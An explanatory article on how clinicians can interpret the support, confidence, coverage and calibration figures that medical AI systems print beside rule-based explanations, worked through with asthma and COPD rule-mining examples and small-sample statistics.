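# Numbers attached to AI explanations in medicine: support, confidence, coverage and how clinicians should read them

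## What a number beside an explanation can refer to

Clinical decision support systems are programs that take in a patient's data and return a prediction, a diagnosis or a recommendation. Some also give the reason in readable statements, called a symbolic explanation, such as an if-then rule, an ordered list of conditions or a chain of inferences. Many systems print a number beside the explanation, labeled support, confidence, precision, coverage or certainty.

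Developers use these labels in different ways. "Confidence" can mean the share of similar past patients who fell ill, or how much of the current patient's record is filled in. A clinician who mistakes the second meaning for the first may think a patient is very sick because the record is nearly complete.

### Three forms of symbolic explanation

The simplest form is a single if-then rule. *Ranking Rule-Based Automatic Explanations for Machine Learning Predictions on Asthma Hospital Encounters* (Zhang and Luo, 2021) gives an example for adults with asthma: if the patient had at least 13 emergency department visits and at least four prescriptions for systemic corticosteroids in the past year, then the patient will likely have an emergency visit or inpatient stay for asthma in the next 12 months. The rule applies only to patients who meet both conditions in the "if" part, so it doesn't classify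 a patient with 12 visits as either high or low risk.

A decision list puts several rules in a fixed order, and the first line whose conditions the patient satisfies settles the answer. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, built one for the risk of stroke in the year after a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm:

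1. Hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body) and age over 60: 58.9%
2. Otherwise, cerebrovascular disorder: 47.8%
3. Otherwise, transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke"): 23.8%
4. Otherwise, blockage and narrowing of the carotid artery, without infarction: 15.8%
5. Otherwise, altered consciousness and age over 60: 16.0%
6. Otherwise, age 70 or under: 4.6%
7. Everyone else: 8.7%

If a 72-year-old man has had a transient ischaemic attack and also has the carotid disease in line 4, line 3 applies first. His risk is given as 23.8%, and line 4 is not used. The order also affects which patients each percentage describes. The 8.7% at the bottom is the risk for people over 70 who matched none of the first five lines, a healthier group than people over 70 in general.

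A chain of inferences starts from facts about the patient and applies rules from a medical knowledge base, a store of statements about diseases and findings, until it reaches a diagnosis. *A Proof-of-Concept for Explainable Disease Diagnosis Using Large Language Models* (Gemou and Lamprou, 2025) describes one such system, called McCoy. A large language model turns medical texts into logical rules ("this diagnosis holds if the patient has this symptom and that one"), and a separate logic program applies the rules to the patient and can print the steps it took. For a case of chickenpox, the printout is a tree with the diagnosis at the root and itching, fatigue, lethargy and high fever among the symptoms beneath it. The program derives lethargy from fatigue, because the knowledge base links the two. It also derives mild fever from loss of appetite, and high fever from mild fever. A doctor reading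 the fever branch can see that it contains no temperature reading and can take one.

### Rules that are the model, and rules that explain one

The stroke list and the asthma rule would look much alike on a screen, but they relate to the prediction differently. The stroke list is the entire model, so anyone with the list and the patient's history can calculate the risk by hand. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls this intrinsic interpretability and contrasts it with post hoc methods, which people apply to a finished model to get some insight into how it reaches its predictions.

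Post hoc methods exist because many models are black boxes, either too complicated for anyone to follow or proprietary. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) notes that "explanation" here means an account of how the model works, not how the world works. She wants developers to build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead. One of her reasons is that a model built to explain a black box cannot match it everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the black box. Developers usually keep black boxes for their accuracy, but Rudin disputes that they are generally more accurate when the data consist of meaningful, structured features.

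Zhang and Luo's asthma system makes its predictions with a black-box model that combines 71 features of the patient. Its rules come from a separate search through past patients' records, not from approximating that model, and the system shows the rules whose conditions the patient meets. *Generalizability of an Automatic Explanation Method for Machine Learning Prediction Results* describes this design as "two models side by side", one for prediction and one for explanation. A rule can therefore be true of past patients without having played any part in the model's prediction for the current one.

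In a decision list, the percentage on a line summarises what happened to past patients and is also the model's prediction for the next one. When the rule is separate from the model, these are two different numbers, and a display may show either.

### One table of 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital reviews the past records of 1,000 adults with asthma. The rule has two conditions: two or more emergency visits in the past year, and no prescription for an inhaled steroid. The outcome is a hospital admission for asthma in the following year. The counts are imaginary.

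| | Admitted | Not admitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule applies | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Rule does not apply | 55 | 895 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all patients who have the outcome, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. It is a reasonable estimate of a patient's chance of the outcome when the clinician knows only that the patient has asthma and belongs to this population.

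Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the rule caught: 45 of 100, or 45%. The other 55 went into hospital without ever meeting the conditions. Positive predictive value is the share of patients caught by the rule who have the outcome: 45 of 50, or 90%. The same 45 people stand on top of both fractions, and only the group underneath differs. That is enough to make one rule look mediocre or excellent. "This rule finds 90% of admissions" would be false here, since it finds fewer than half. (When the patients are past records and the flag is an if-then rule, positive predictive value is the same fraction as rule confidence.)

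Positive predictive value also depends on where the patients come from. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, explain that it rises and falls with the base rate, while sensitivity and specificity generally hold steady. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the rule leaves alone, here 895 of 900. The relation is:

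positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

With the figures in the table, this comes to 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.005), or 0.90. The result would be different in a group of general practices where only 1% of asthma patients go into hospital in a year. Among 10,000 patients there, 100 would have the outcome, and the rule would catch 45 of them, the same proportion as before. At the same error rate of 5 in 900, it would also flag 55 of the 9,900 patients without the outcome. The positive predictive value would then be 45 of 100, so the hospital's 90% would be twice the true figure even though the rule is the same. The 45% is itself approximate because, as Monaghan and colleagues note, sensitivity and specificity can shift somewhat between populations.

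### Four readings of "confidence 90%"

Now put the rule on a screen. A woman of 34 with asthma comes to the clinic, and the system displays this imaginary message:

> High risk of admission for asthma within 12 months. Two or more emergency visits in the past year and no inhaled steroid prescription. Confidence 90%.

The 90% could describe past patients, the model's behaviour, the contents of her record or of a knowledge base, or how often the system has been right.

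If the number describes past patients, it is the 45 of 50 from the table. Zhang and Luo use "confidence" in this sense, to mean the percentage of past records meeting a rule's conditions that also have the outcome. The clinician may conclude that the woman resembles a group in which nine in ten were admitted to hospital, against one in ten of all asthma patients, and that an early review makes sense. But the count uses only two facts about her, so anything else the clinician knows can still change the estimate, for instance that both emergency visits were for a sprained ankle.

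The same 90% might come from a test of the model. A post hoc method called Anchors looks for a rule that, when satisfied, usually keeps the model's prediction the same. The software generates variants of the patient that satisfy the rule and checks how often the model returns the same prediction. *MAnchors* (2025), which presents a faster version of the method, defines this precision as how reliably the rule preserves the prediction among such inputs. Here, 90% would mean that nine in ten made-up patients who met the same two conditions were also rated high risk. The test doesn't use actual admissions, so the figure would still be 90% even if the model were wrong about every one of these patients. The clinician therefore learns nothing from it about the patient's chance of going into hospital. It does help with checking the inputs. If the patient gets a steroid inhaler from a pharmacy whose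 prescriptions never reach the record, the reason shown for the prediction no longer holds, and someone should correct the record and run the model again.

"Confidence" can also refer to a model's own output. Many models give each option a value between 0 and 1, and *Machine learning-driven decision support for antibiotic optimization in typhoid fever* uses those values to define confidence in two ways. On the absolute measure, a recommendation is confident if the top drug's probability is at least 0.5. On the relative measure, the top drug only has to lead the runner-up by at least 0.01. If the two best drugs for a patient come out at 0.32 and 0.30, the recommendation is ambiguous on the absolute measure but confident on the relative one. A doctor who sees only the word "confident" therefore cannot tell whether the top drug was well ahead or nearly tied with the next.

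Some numbers measure how complete the patient's record is. Das (2026), in *Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping*, describes a diagnostic program, CKG Reasoner, whose "Confidence Score" measures evidence completeness, the weighted share of relevant findings that the record contains, whatever they showed. Das warns that the score is not a calibrated probability, though the program labels scores of 0.80 and above "High". A full record of normal results would get the top score. For the woman in the clinic, 90% would mean that her record contains most of the relevant findings, but it would not indicate her risk. A low score would be more useful to the clinician, because it is a reason to fill the gaps before relying on the diagnosis.

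Others come from weights in a knowledge base. *GlaKG* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing glaucoma with 11 clinical rules, each weighted 1, 2 or 3 for weak, moderate or strong. The system adds up the weights of the rules that a patient's measurements trigger, to an attainable maximum of 18. *Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (2026) instead gives each fact a degree of truth between 0 and 1, based on how tentatively the source text is worded. A 90% of this kind would mean that the woman fits what the developers, or the texts they drew on, treat as strong evidence. The number is only as reliable as those judgements, so it makes sense to check which rules applied and who set their weights.

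Another reading, which many people will assume without thinking, is that when this system prints 90% it is right nine times in ten. *Acute myocardial infarction prognosis prediction with reliable and interpretable artificial intelligence system* notes that users take a system's 0-to-1 output for a likelihood, although such values are mostly unreliable. Its own system adjusts them to match how often it is correct. Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. If someone has checked this agreement on patients like those in this clinic, the clinician may take 90% as the woman's chance of admission.

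That sounds like the conclusion from counting past patients, but it leaves less room for adjustment. The 45 of 50 came from counting people who shared two facts. A model's output may already reflect her age, her smoking and much else in the record, so a clinician who raises the estimate because she smokes could be counting the smoking twice. This is hard to know with a black box. Rudin objects to such models partly because people who cannot see what went into a risk estimate cannot easily judge how much outside information should change it.

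A history of being right can also mean accuracy over all patients, which is a much weaker claim. If a system flags 100 of the same 1,000 people, 50 correctly and 50 wrongly, and misses the other 50 admissions, it makes 100 mistakes and is 90% accurate. A program that answers "no admission" every time is also 90% accurate. If the 90% on the screen is this kind of accuracy, the woman has a one in two chance of admission, because she is one of the 100 flagged patients.

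## Support, confidence and lift: counts of past patients

When the number beside a rule describes past patients, the developers got it by counting records. They start with the records that satisfy both the rule's conditions and its outcome, and then compare that count with something else. Four measures come out of this:

- support = records with both the conditions and the outcome ÷ all records
- rule confidence = records with both ÷ records that satisfy the conditions
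- commonality = records with both ÷ records that have the outcome
- lift = rule confidence ÷ base rate

A real rule shows how much the four can differ. Zhang and Luo used records of adults with asthma at University of Washington Medicine, a health system with three hospitals and 12 clinics. One of their rules applies to patients who had 9 to 17 primary or principal asthma diagnoses in the past year, received asthma prescriptions at least 16 times, never saw their primary care provider, and are not White. The outcome is a hospital encounter, meaning an emergency visit or inpatient stay for asthma in the next 12 months. In the data from 2011 to 2017, 87 records met the conditions, and 45 of those had the outcome. The imaginary rule about emergency visits and inhaled steroids also had 45 patients who met its conditions and had the outcome, which makes the two rules easy to compare.

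| Measure | Imaginary rule | Washington rule |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 45 of 1,000 = 4.5% | 45 of 68,244 = 0.07% |
| Rule confidence | 45 of 50 = 90% | 45 of 87 = 51.7% |
| Commonality | 45 of 100 = 45% | 45 of 1,184 = 3.8% |
| Base rate | 100 of 1,000 = 10% | 1,184 of 68,244 = 1.74% |
| Lift | 9 | about 30 |

### Reading the four measures

Rule confidence is a positive predictive value, so a clinician can conclude from the Washington rule that about half of the past records like this one were followed by a hospital encounter. Each record covers one patient in one year, so someone who met the conditions three years in a row could account for three of the 87 records. Zhang and Luo also count only encounters at University of Washington Medicine. Some of the 42 records without the outcome may belong to patients who went to an emergency department elsewhere, in which case the true share is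 higher than 51.7%.

Commonality is the same fraction as sensitivity. A care manager who phoned only the patients meeting this rule would have missed 1,139 of the 1,184 records with a hospital encounter. That miss rate would be unacceptable for a screening test, but it matters less here because nobody uses the rule alone to find patients.

Support has no everyday clinical counterpart. It equals commonality multiplied by the base rate, so it can be low because few patients with the outcome meet the conditions, because the outcome is rare, or both. It can never exceed the base rate. The Washington rule had a support of 0.07%, and even a rule that found every hospital encounter would have had a support of only 1.74%.

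Lift compares the rule's patients with the average patient. The imaginary rule has the higher confidence but the lower lift, because one in ten of all the imaginary patients went into hospital. A lift of 1 means that patients who met the rule's conditions had the outcome as often as average. Because confidence cannot exceed 100%, lift cannot exceed 10 in the imaginary hospital or about 58 in the Washington data. These different limits make lifts hard to compare between diseases. A large lift can also go with a small risk. If one patient in 10,000 has some outcome, a lift of 30 means a risk of three in 1,000 for patients who meet the rule's conditions.

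### How the software finds rules

Software, rather than a researcher at the University of Washington, produced the rule about primary care visits. *Automatically Explaining Machine Learning Prediction Results on Asthma Hospital Visits* (Luo, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) describes how the software finds such rules in data from Intermountain Healthcare, a health system in Utah and Idaho.

The software divides each continuous measurement into ranges, so that a number of prescriptions becomes a condition such as "16 or more". It then takes only the records that have the outcome and lists every combination of conditions shared by enough of them to meet the minimum commonality. For each combination, it counts the records without the outcome that also satisfy the conditions, and it drops the rule if the confidence is too low. With a minimum confidence of 50%, a combination shared by 45 records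 with the outcome can have at most 45 without it, and the software stops counting at the 46th. The Washington rule had 42, so four more would have removed it.

At Washington, a rule needed a confidence of at least 50%, a commonality of at least 1% and no more than five conditions. The 1% minimum works out to 12 of 1,184 records. Two of the rules Zhang and Luo print have exactly 12, which is few enough to make their percentages unreliable.

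In *Testing the Generalizability of an Automated Method for Explaining Machine Learning Predictions*, Tong, Messinger and Luo report that 2,400,948 rules still passed in the same Washington data. They removed a rule whenever a shorter version of it had a confidence no more than 15 percentage points lower, which left 257,898. An asthma specialist then marked the values that could plausibly go with a higher risk of a hospital visit, and removing every rule that contained any other value left 227,621.

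Two of the retained rules show how an extra condition changes these numbers. Among records with at least seven asthma-related emergency visits in a year, 39 of 51 had a hospital encounter the following year, a confidence of 76.5%. Among those whose patient was also single, 34 of 37 did, or 91.9%. The gain of 15.4 percentage points was just enough to keep the longer rule, though commonality fell from 3.3% to 2.9%. An added condition can never increase commonality or support, because it can only remove records, but it can raise or lower confidence.

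All the rules point toward a bad outcome, because the software searches only for such rules and the specialist's marks exclude values favorable to the patient. A clinician will therefore never see a rule that gives a reason to expect the patient to stay well.

### A 1% threshold with two meanings

Luo (2016), in *Automatically Explaining Machine Learning Prediction Results*, used an earlier version of the method to explain predictions of type 2 diabetes. The threshold was also 1%, but for support rather than commonality. The training set had roughly 7,960 patients, so a rule needed about 80 who met its conditions and were later diagnosed. In the asthma work at Washington, where the threshold was 1% commonality, 12 records out of 68,244 were enough.

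Luo and colleagues made this change because support works badly when the outcome is rare. A high minimum support leaves too few rules to explain most predictions, while a very low one makes the computer run short of memory on candidate rules that it will later discard. At Washington, a minimum support of 1% would have required 683 records with both the conditions and the outcome, or 58% of all the hospital encounters in the data. The highest commonality among the rules that Zhang and Luo print is 6.7%.

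*Automatically Explaining Machine Learning Predictions on Severe Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease Exacerbations* (Zeng, Arjomandi and Luo, 2022) describes commonality as essentially support calculated on the records with the bad outcome. (Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or COPD, is a lasting lung disease that makes breathing difficult.) Anyone who reads "support 1%" therefore needs to know which records the percentage is based on. Luo and colleagues also describe both support and commonality as showing a rule's "coverage", which is confusing because rule coverage more often means the share of all records that satisfy the rule's conditions, whatever happened afterwards. For the Washington rule, that share is 87 of 68,244, or 0.13%.

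### Why 51.7% and 10.45% can both be true

The prediction model at Washington ranks patients by risk and flags the top 10%, and the system then shows the rules that match each flagged patient. The developers tested this on 2018 data, which they had not used to build the model or the rules. The model flagged 1,464 of 14,644 patients, and 153 of the flagged patients had a hospital encounter. Its positive predictive value was 10.45%, while the rule on the screen might have a confidence of 51.7%.

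The two percentages describe different groups. The 51.7% is for 87 records from 2011 to 2017, about one in every 780, all with very many asthma diagnoses and prescriptions. The 10.45% is for the one in ten patients the model flagged in 2018.

The model's positive predictive value is low because it flagged 1,464 patients, while only 218 patients in the test data had a hospital encounter. Even a perfect ranking could not have raised the value above 14.9% (218 of 1,464). The model did find 153 of the 218, or 70.2%. Flagging a smaller share of patients would probably have raised the positive predictive value but missed more of the people who needed help.

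The rule's confidence, on the other hand, is never below 50% for any patient, because the software discards every rule under that minimum. A rule at 51.7% is therefore near the bottom of the scale. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that 50% may not seem high, but note that it is well above both the base rate and their own model's positive predictive value of 22.65%. They also want the minimum to be high enough for users to trust the explanations. That is a reasonable aim for a designer, but it means they chose the minimum partly for its effect on the reader.

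If a patient is flagged and also satisfies the Washington rule, neither percentage is her own probability of a hospital encounter. The 10.45% is an average over flagged patients, some of whom may have much milder histories than hers, and the 51.7% is based on only four facts in her record. Luo and colleagues illustrate how much the other facts can matter with two patients who satisfy the same rule. The model correctly predicts a hospital visit for one and none for the other, because the second has characteristics that offset the risk. The system shows the rule only for the first patient, but the rule's confidence is an average over patients of both kinds.

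### How the rules did on later patients

The obvious way to check a rule is to recalculate its confidence on patients from a later year. Zhang and Luo do not report doing this. They show the rules for eight patients from 2018, but the percentages beside the rules come from the 2011 to 2017 records. Two other papers, one by Luo and colleagues and one by Zeng and colleagues, test their systems on a later year by counting how many correctly flagged patients satisfied at least one rule. Neither paper gives the rules' confidence in that year or the number of wrongly flagged patients who satisfied a rule.

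Luo asked two outside doctors to judge all 415 of his diabetes rules. One found 97.8% of them clinically meaningful, and the other 98.3%. The rules are therefore plausible to doctors, but a plausible rule can still have the wrong percentage attached to it. The rules had also already passed a filter that allowed only values a diabetes specialist considered meaningful.

For the Washington rules there is an indirect answer. Zhang and Luo tested how sensitive their ranking of rules was to its settings, and they averaged the result over all flagged patients from 2018 who satisfied at least one rule. The divisor in that average is 1,040. They also report that 134 correctly flagged patients had a rule. If both figures mean what they appear to mean, the other 906 patients had a flag, a rule and no hospital encounter. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

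| Flagged patients, 2018 | Hospital encounter | No encounter | Total | Share with encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one rule | 134 | 906 | 1,040 | 12.9% |
| No rule | 19 | 405 | 424 | 4.5% |
| All flagged | 153 | 1,311 | 1,464 | 10.45% |

These results deserve some caution because Zhang and Luo do not state them. If they are right, the system could show a rule for 69% of the wrongly flagged patients. Only about one in eight of the flagged patients with a rule later had a hospital encounter, although every rule had a confidence of at least 50%.

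This could happen even if no single rule is wrong. Suppose the same five people, who all later go into hospital, satisfy each of ten rules, and each rule also applies to a different five people who stay well. Every rule then has a confidence of 50%, but 55 people satisfy at least one rule, and only five of them (9%) go into hospital. The Washington system has 227,621 rules, and correctly flagged patients who satisfied at least one rule satisfied over 5,000 on average, so many of its rules could overlap in this way.

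The rules may also have done worse on new patients than on the records the software chose them from. The published figures don't show how much of the gap comes from each cause. A falling base rate explains little of it at Washington, where the share of records with the outcome fell from 1.74% to 1.49%. If the rule's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, its confidence would fall from 51.7% to about 48%. The base rate could matter much more in the COPD data, where Zeng and colleagues found the outcome in 5.66% of the records they used for finding rules and 2.42% of those from the test year. On the same assumption, a rule with a confidence of 50% would fall to about 29%.

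For a flagged patient who has a rule attached, a clinician should therefore start with a risk estimate closer to one in eight than one in two, unless someone has checked that rule on recent patients. One in eight is an average, and the risk is probably well above that for a patient with seven or more asthma-related emergency visits in the past year.

### When no rule appears

Explanation coverage is the share of a model's predictions for which the system can produce any explanation. Zeng and colleagues count a prediction as explained if the system finds at least one rule whose conditions the patient satisfies and whose outcome matches the model's prediction.

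Tong and colleagues report coverage at Washington as 87.6%, or 134 of the 153 correctly flagged patients. These papers usually report coverage this way, but a clinician cannot use the figure directly, because nobody knows when a patient is flagged whether the flag is correct. Among all flagged patients, coverage appears to be 1,040 of 1,464, or 71%, which would leave about three in ten without a rule.

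Zhang and Luo attribute missing explanations to rare reasons for a bad outcome. Their example is a patient with three to seven asthma medications, at least 11 medications in total, a drug or material allergy and at least one active problem on the problem list. None of this sounds rare for someone with asthma and other illnesses. A rule can also be missing because too few of the patients who fit the pattern were hospitalized, which seems more likely here. The model's prediction for such a patient can still be correct, since the model combines 71 features and a rule may use only five conditions.

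A missing rule seems to carry some information. In the table above, 4.5% of flagged patients without a rule had a hospital encounter. That is about a third of the figure for flagged patients with a rule, but three times the 2018 base rate of 1.49%. Dismissing a flag because the system gave no reason for it would therefore be a mistake, although the 4.5% is a rough figure because it comes from only 19 patients.

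Developers can raise explanation coverage by accepting weaker rules. Luo and colleagues recommend lower thresholds when an outcome is hard to predict, so that most correctly flagged patients still get an explanation. *Generalizability of an Automatic Explanation Method for Machine Learning Prediction Results* follows this advice for asthma patients at Kaiser Permanente Southern California. It sets the minimum confidence at 25% and the minimum commonality at 0.08%, and reaches 97.6% coverage. The system could therefore explain a predicted hospital visit with a rule even if most past patients who matched that rule had no such visit.

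The table compares the five systems. The lowest possible lift is the minimum confidence divided by the base rate, and the coverage is for correctly flagged patients only.

| Source | Outcome | Base rate | Minimum confidence | Lowest possible lift | Explanation coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo | Type 2 diabetes | 19% | 50% | 2.6 | 87.4% |
| Luo and colleagues | Asthma, Intermountain | 3.59% | 50% | 14 | 89.7% |
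| Tong and colleagues | Asthma, Washington | 1.74% | 50% | 29 | 87.6% |
| *Generalizability of an Automatic Explanation Method* | Asthma, Kaiser Permanente | 2.42% | 25% | 10 | 97.6% |
| Zeng and colleagues | COPD, Washington | 5.66% | 50% | 9 | 97.1% |

A confidence of 50% corresponds to quite different relative risks in the first and third rows. A diabetes rule at the 50% minimum describes patients with under three times the average risk, while an asthma rule at Washington with the same confidence describes patients with about 29 times the average. The Kaiser rules have the lowest minimum confidence, but even the weakest of them describes patients whose risk is a higher multiple of the average than that of patients under a diabetes rule at 50%.

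An empty screen can also mean that the model did not flag the patient, since the system shows rules only for flagged patients. At Intermountain, 812 patients in the test year went on to have an asthma hospital visit, and the model missed 376 of them. Luo and colleagues report that 562 of the 812 satisfied at least one rule, including 391 whom the model had flagged. The model had not flagged the other 171, so the screen would have shown no rules for them.

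## How reliable a rule's percentage is: small counts, selection and conflicting rules

A rule confidence of 63% means that 63% of the past records that met the rule's conditions also had the outcome it predicts. For the next patient who meets those conditions, 63% is only an estimate of the chance of that outcome. It may be based on very few records, or the software may have picked the rule because its percentage happened to be high. The patient may also meet the conditions of other rules with quite different percentages.

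### Twelve events in 19 records

One rule in Zhang and Luo's asthma data applies to patients who are not White, had an asthma outpatient visit in the last 104 days, and in the past year had at least 12 different asthma medications, at least 12 encounters and no more than 82 laboratory tests. Nineteen records met these conditions, and a hospital encounter followed in 12 of them, or 63.2%. Another rule applies to patients who had an asthma flare-up in the last 110 days, whose most recent visit was an emergency visit, and who had 9 to 17 primary or principal asthma diagnoses in the past year. Of the 127 records that met these conditions, 79, or 62.2%, were followed by a hospital encounter.

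If one of the 12 patients had stayed well, the first rule's percentage would have dropped by more than five points. The same change among the 79 would have lowered the second rule's percentage by less than one point, although the two rules look equally strong on a screen.

A 95% confidence interval puts a size on this uncertainty. ("Confidence" here is a statistician's term and has nothing to do with rule confidence.) The method produces a range from the counts, and if researchers drew many samples and calculated a range from each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true share. For small samples, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian alternative called the Jeffreys interval. With x records that have the outcome among n that meet the conditions, the Wilson interval is:

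- center = (x + z²/2) ÷ (n + z²)
- margin = z × √[x(n − x)/n + z²/4] ÷ (n + z²)

Here z is 1.96, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its middle. For 12 of 19, the steps are:

1. z² is 3.84, so the center is (12 + 1.92) ÷ (19 + 3.84) = 13.92 ÷ 22.84 = 0.609.
2. Under the root, 12 × 7 ÷ 19 is 4.42, and adding 0.96 gives 5.38. The square root is 2.32.
3. The margin is 1.96 × 2.32 ÷ 22.84 = 0.199.
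4. The interval runs from 0.609 − 0.199 to 0.609 + 0.199, or from 41% to 81%.

The range for 12 of 19 patients is 41% to 81%. If the true share were 41%, a group of 19 would have about eight hospital encounters on average, and 12 would be about the most that chance could plausibly produce. If it were 81%, the average would be about 15, and 12 would be about the fewest. For 79 of 127 patients, the same calculation gives 54% to 70%. A clinician can therefore be fairly sure that more than half of patients like those 127 will have a hospital encounter, but not that more than half of patients like the 19 will.

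Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, the Wald interval, which is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Brown and his coauthors warn that this interval is unreliable, and that so is the usual textbook advice on when it is safe to use. For the rule about single patients with at least seven asthma-related emergency visits, 34 of 37 records had the outcome. The Wald interval for this rule ends at 100.7%, which is above the possible maximum. The Wilson interval is 79% to 97%.

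Even the Wilson interval is probably too narrow for these data. It assumes that the 19 records are independent, but one patient can supply records for several years, and a patient who is hospitalised after one bad year is likely to be hospitalised after the next. If the 19 records came from 12 people, they would carry less information than records from 19 different people.

### Why a minimum commonality leaves the problem in place

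The Washington system's minimum commonality of 1% guarantees that a rule has at least 12 events, which stops a rule with one event in one record from appearing as 100%. But the width of the interval depends mostly on how many records meet the rule's conditions, and the threshold sets no separate minimum for that number.

Among rules with exactly 12 events, those with the highest percentages come from the fewest records. A rule with 12 events in 24 records has a percentage of 50%, with an interval of 31% to 69%, while one with 12 in 13 has 92%. A reader who picks the rules with the highest percentages from such a list will therefore pick the smallest groups.

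Rules near the minimum are also common. Zhang and Luo report that most commonality values in their system are at the low end of the range. Estimating a share of about 60% to within 10 points either way takes roughly 90 records, and only four of the 24 rules they print have that many. Raising the threshold enough to guarantee that precision would remove most of the explanations.

The cheapest improvement is to print the counts. "12 of 19" warns the reader in a way that "63%" doesn't.

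### Why selected rules look better than they are

Suppose the software tries 1,000 rules, each matching 20 past records, and that for every rule the true share of matching patients who go into hospital is 40%. With a minimum confidence of 50%, none should pass.

By chance, about 245 of the 1,000 rules will have 10 or more events in their 20 records, and the software will keep only those. Their average confidence will be 54%, and one or two will show 75% or more. On next year's patients, they would all fall back to about 40%. The arithmetic is correct, but the software used the same records to choose the rules and to calculate their percentages, so it kept rules whose percentages were high by chance.

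A Wilson interval does not correct for this, because it assumes that someone chose the rule before looking at the counts. For a rule that held in 15 of 20 cases, the interval runs from 53% to 89%, which excludes the true rate of 40%.

How much the percentages rise depends on the size of the groups and how good the rules really are. With 200 records behind each rule instead of 20, only two or three of the 1,000 would pass the minimum. If the true share were 60%, most of the rules with 20 records would pass, at an average of 63%, an exaggeration of only three points. The rules to distrust are those with few records and a percentage just above the minimum, because rules that should have failed end up there. The rule with 12 of 19 has few records, and another printed rule, with 14 of 28, has exactly the minimum confidence.

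At Washington, 2,400,948 rules passed the thresholds, so the search was much larger than 1,000 rules. The display then adds another round of selection, because a correctly flagged patient with any rules has over 5,000 on average and the system shows about three by default. Zhang and Luo rank the rules with a score that rewards high confidence, high commonality, few conditions, conditions that higher-ranked rules have not already used, and a link to something the clinician can do. All the Washington rules have such a link, and the first rule has no higher-ranked rule to repeat, so it is the one with the best mix of confidence, commonality and brevity. Chance has probably raised its percentage more than most. For later rules, avoiding repetition has 50 times the weight of confidence, so the next two can have much lower percentages.

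### Correcting for the search

The most direct correction is to recalculate each percentage on held-out data, meaning records the software did not use to find the rules. This is hard to do for individual rules. Nineteen records out of 68,244 correspond to about four of the 14,644 records from 2018, which is too few to confirm or refute a figure of 63%.

Developers can check rules in groups instead. They could take every 2018 patient whose top rule showed 60% to 65% and count how many had a hospital encounter. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) gives a bound that helps estimate how many patients this needs. If a set of predictions is off by 20 percentage points on average across a whole population, at most about 0.4% of possible samples of 500 would show an average error below five points. A few hundred patients are therefore enough to reveal a large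 exaggeration if the sample is unbiased. The check would still not show which rules in the group were wrong.

Another correction accounts for the number of rules tried. The simplest form, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 2,400,948 rules, a result would count as significant only if chance alone would produce it at most about once in 48 million tries.

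The effect of the Bonferroni correction depends on the question. Nearly every rule passes if the question is whether patients who meet it have more hospital encounters than average. At the base rate of 1.74%, 19 records should contain about a third of one event, and the chance of getting 12 is tiny even after millions of attempts. But if the question is whether the true share is above the 50% minimum, 12 of 19 fails even without correction, because a fair coin gives at least 12 heads in 19 tosses about 18% of the time. Even 34 of 37, the strongest evidence among the printed rules, narrowly fails after correction, though a true share of 50% would produce a result at least that high only about once in 16 million tries. Bonferroni is stricter than it needs to be when rules overlap as much as these do, so that failure should not count heavily against the rule. The data show beyond doubt that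 these patients are at much higher risk than average, but how high the risk is remains much less certain.

Shrinkage changes the percentage itself. It pulls each estimate toward a more typical value, and pulls harder when there are few records:

shrunken estimate = (events + k × base rate) ÷ (records + k)

This is the same as adding k imaginary records in which the outcome occurs at the base rate. If k is 20, for example, the rule with 12 of 19 falls from 63% to 32%, while the rule with 79 of 127 falls only from 62% to 54%. Developers would choose k by trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts outcomes in held-out patients.

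The base rate may be too low a target. A patient with seven asthma-related emergency visits in a year differs from a typical asthma patient by more than chance. It makes more sense to shrink a long rule's percentage toward that of a shorter version of the same rule. Dropping the condition that the patient is single changes the rule's count from 34 of 37 (92%) to 39 of 51 (76%). Shrinking toward 76% with the same k lowers the 92% to 86%. Letham and colleagues mention a similar earlier method, the Hierarchical Association Rule Model, which estimates the percentages of all the rules jointly and conservatively.

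### Three rules for one patient

Better estimates for each rule would still leave a clinician with several of them. The fourth patient whose rules Zhang and Luo print met the conditions of these three, and all three would appear on the screen:

| Conditions | Events and records | Rule confidence | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 7 asthma-related emergency visits in the past year; single | 34 of 37 | 92% | 79% to 97% |
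| 9 to 17 primary or principal asthma diagnoses in the past year; last asthma outpatient visit at least 365 days ago | 66 of 105 | 63% | 53% to 71% |
| At least 28 asthma diagnoses in the past year; no outpatient visit | 16 of 19 | 84% | 62% to 94% |

The intervals for the first two rules don't overlap, so small counts alone probably don't explain the gap between 92% and 63%. The percentages differ because they describe different groups of people.

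The average of the three percentages is 80%, but that isn't the risk of any group. This patient belongs to the group of people who meet all six conditions, and the table has no count for that group. The printed figures put almost no limit on its risk. Three of the 37 records in the first row had no hospital encounter, as did 39 of the 105 in the middle row and three of the 19 in the last. The same three records could be counted in all three rows. If they were the only records that met all six conditions, the share with a hospital encounter would be 0%. If every record that met all six had a hospital encounter, the share would be 100%. A share near 0% is medically very hard to believe, but the three percentages don't rule it out.

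Multiplying the three percentages is worse. The product is 49%, lower than any of the three, and each further rule that pointed to danger would lower it again. Multiplication gives the chance that three independent events all happen, but these rules all concern the same event.

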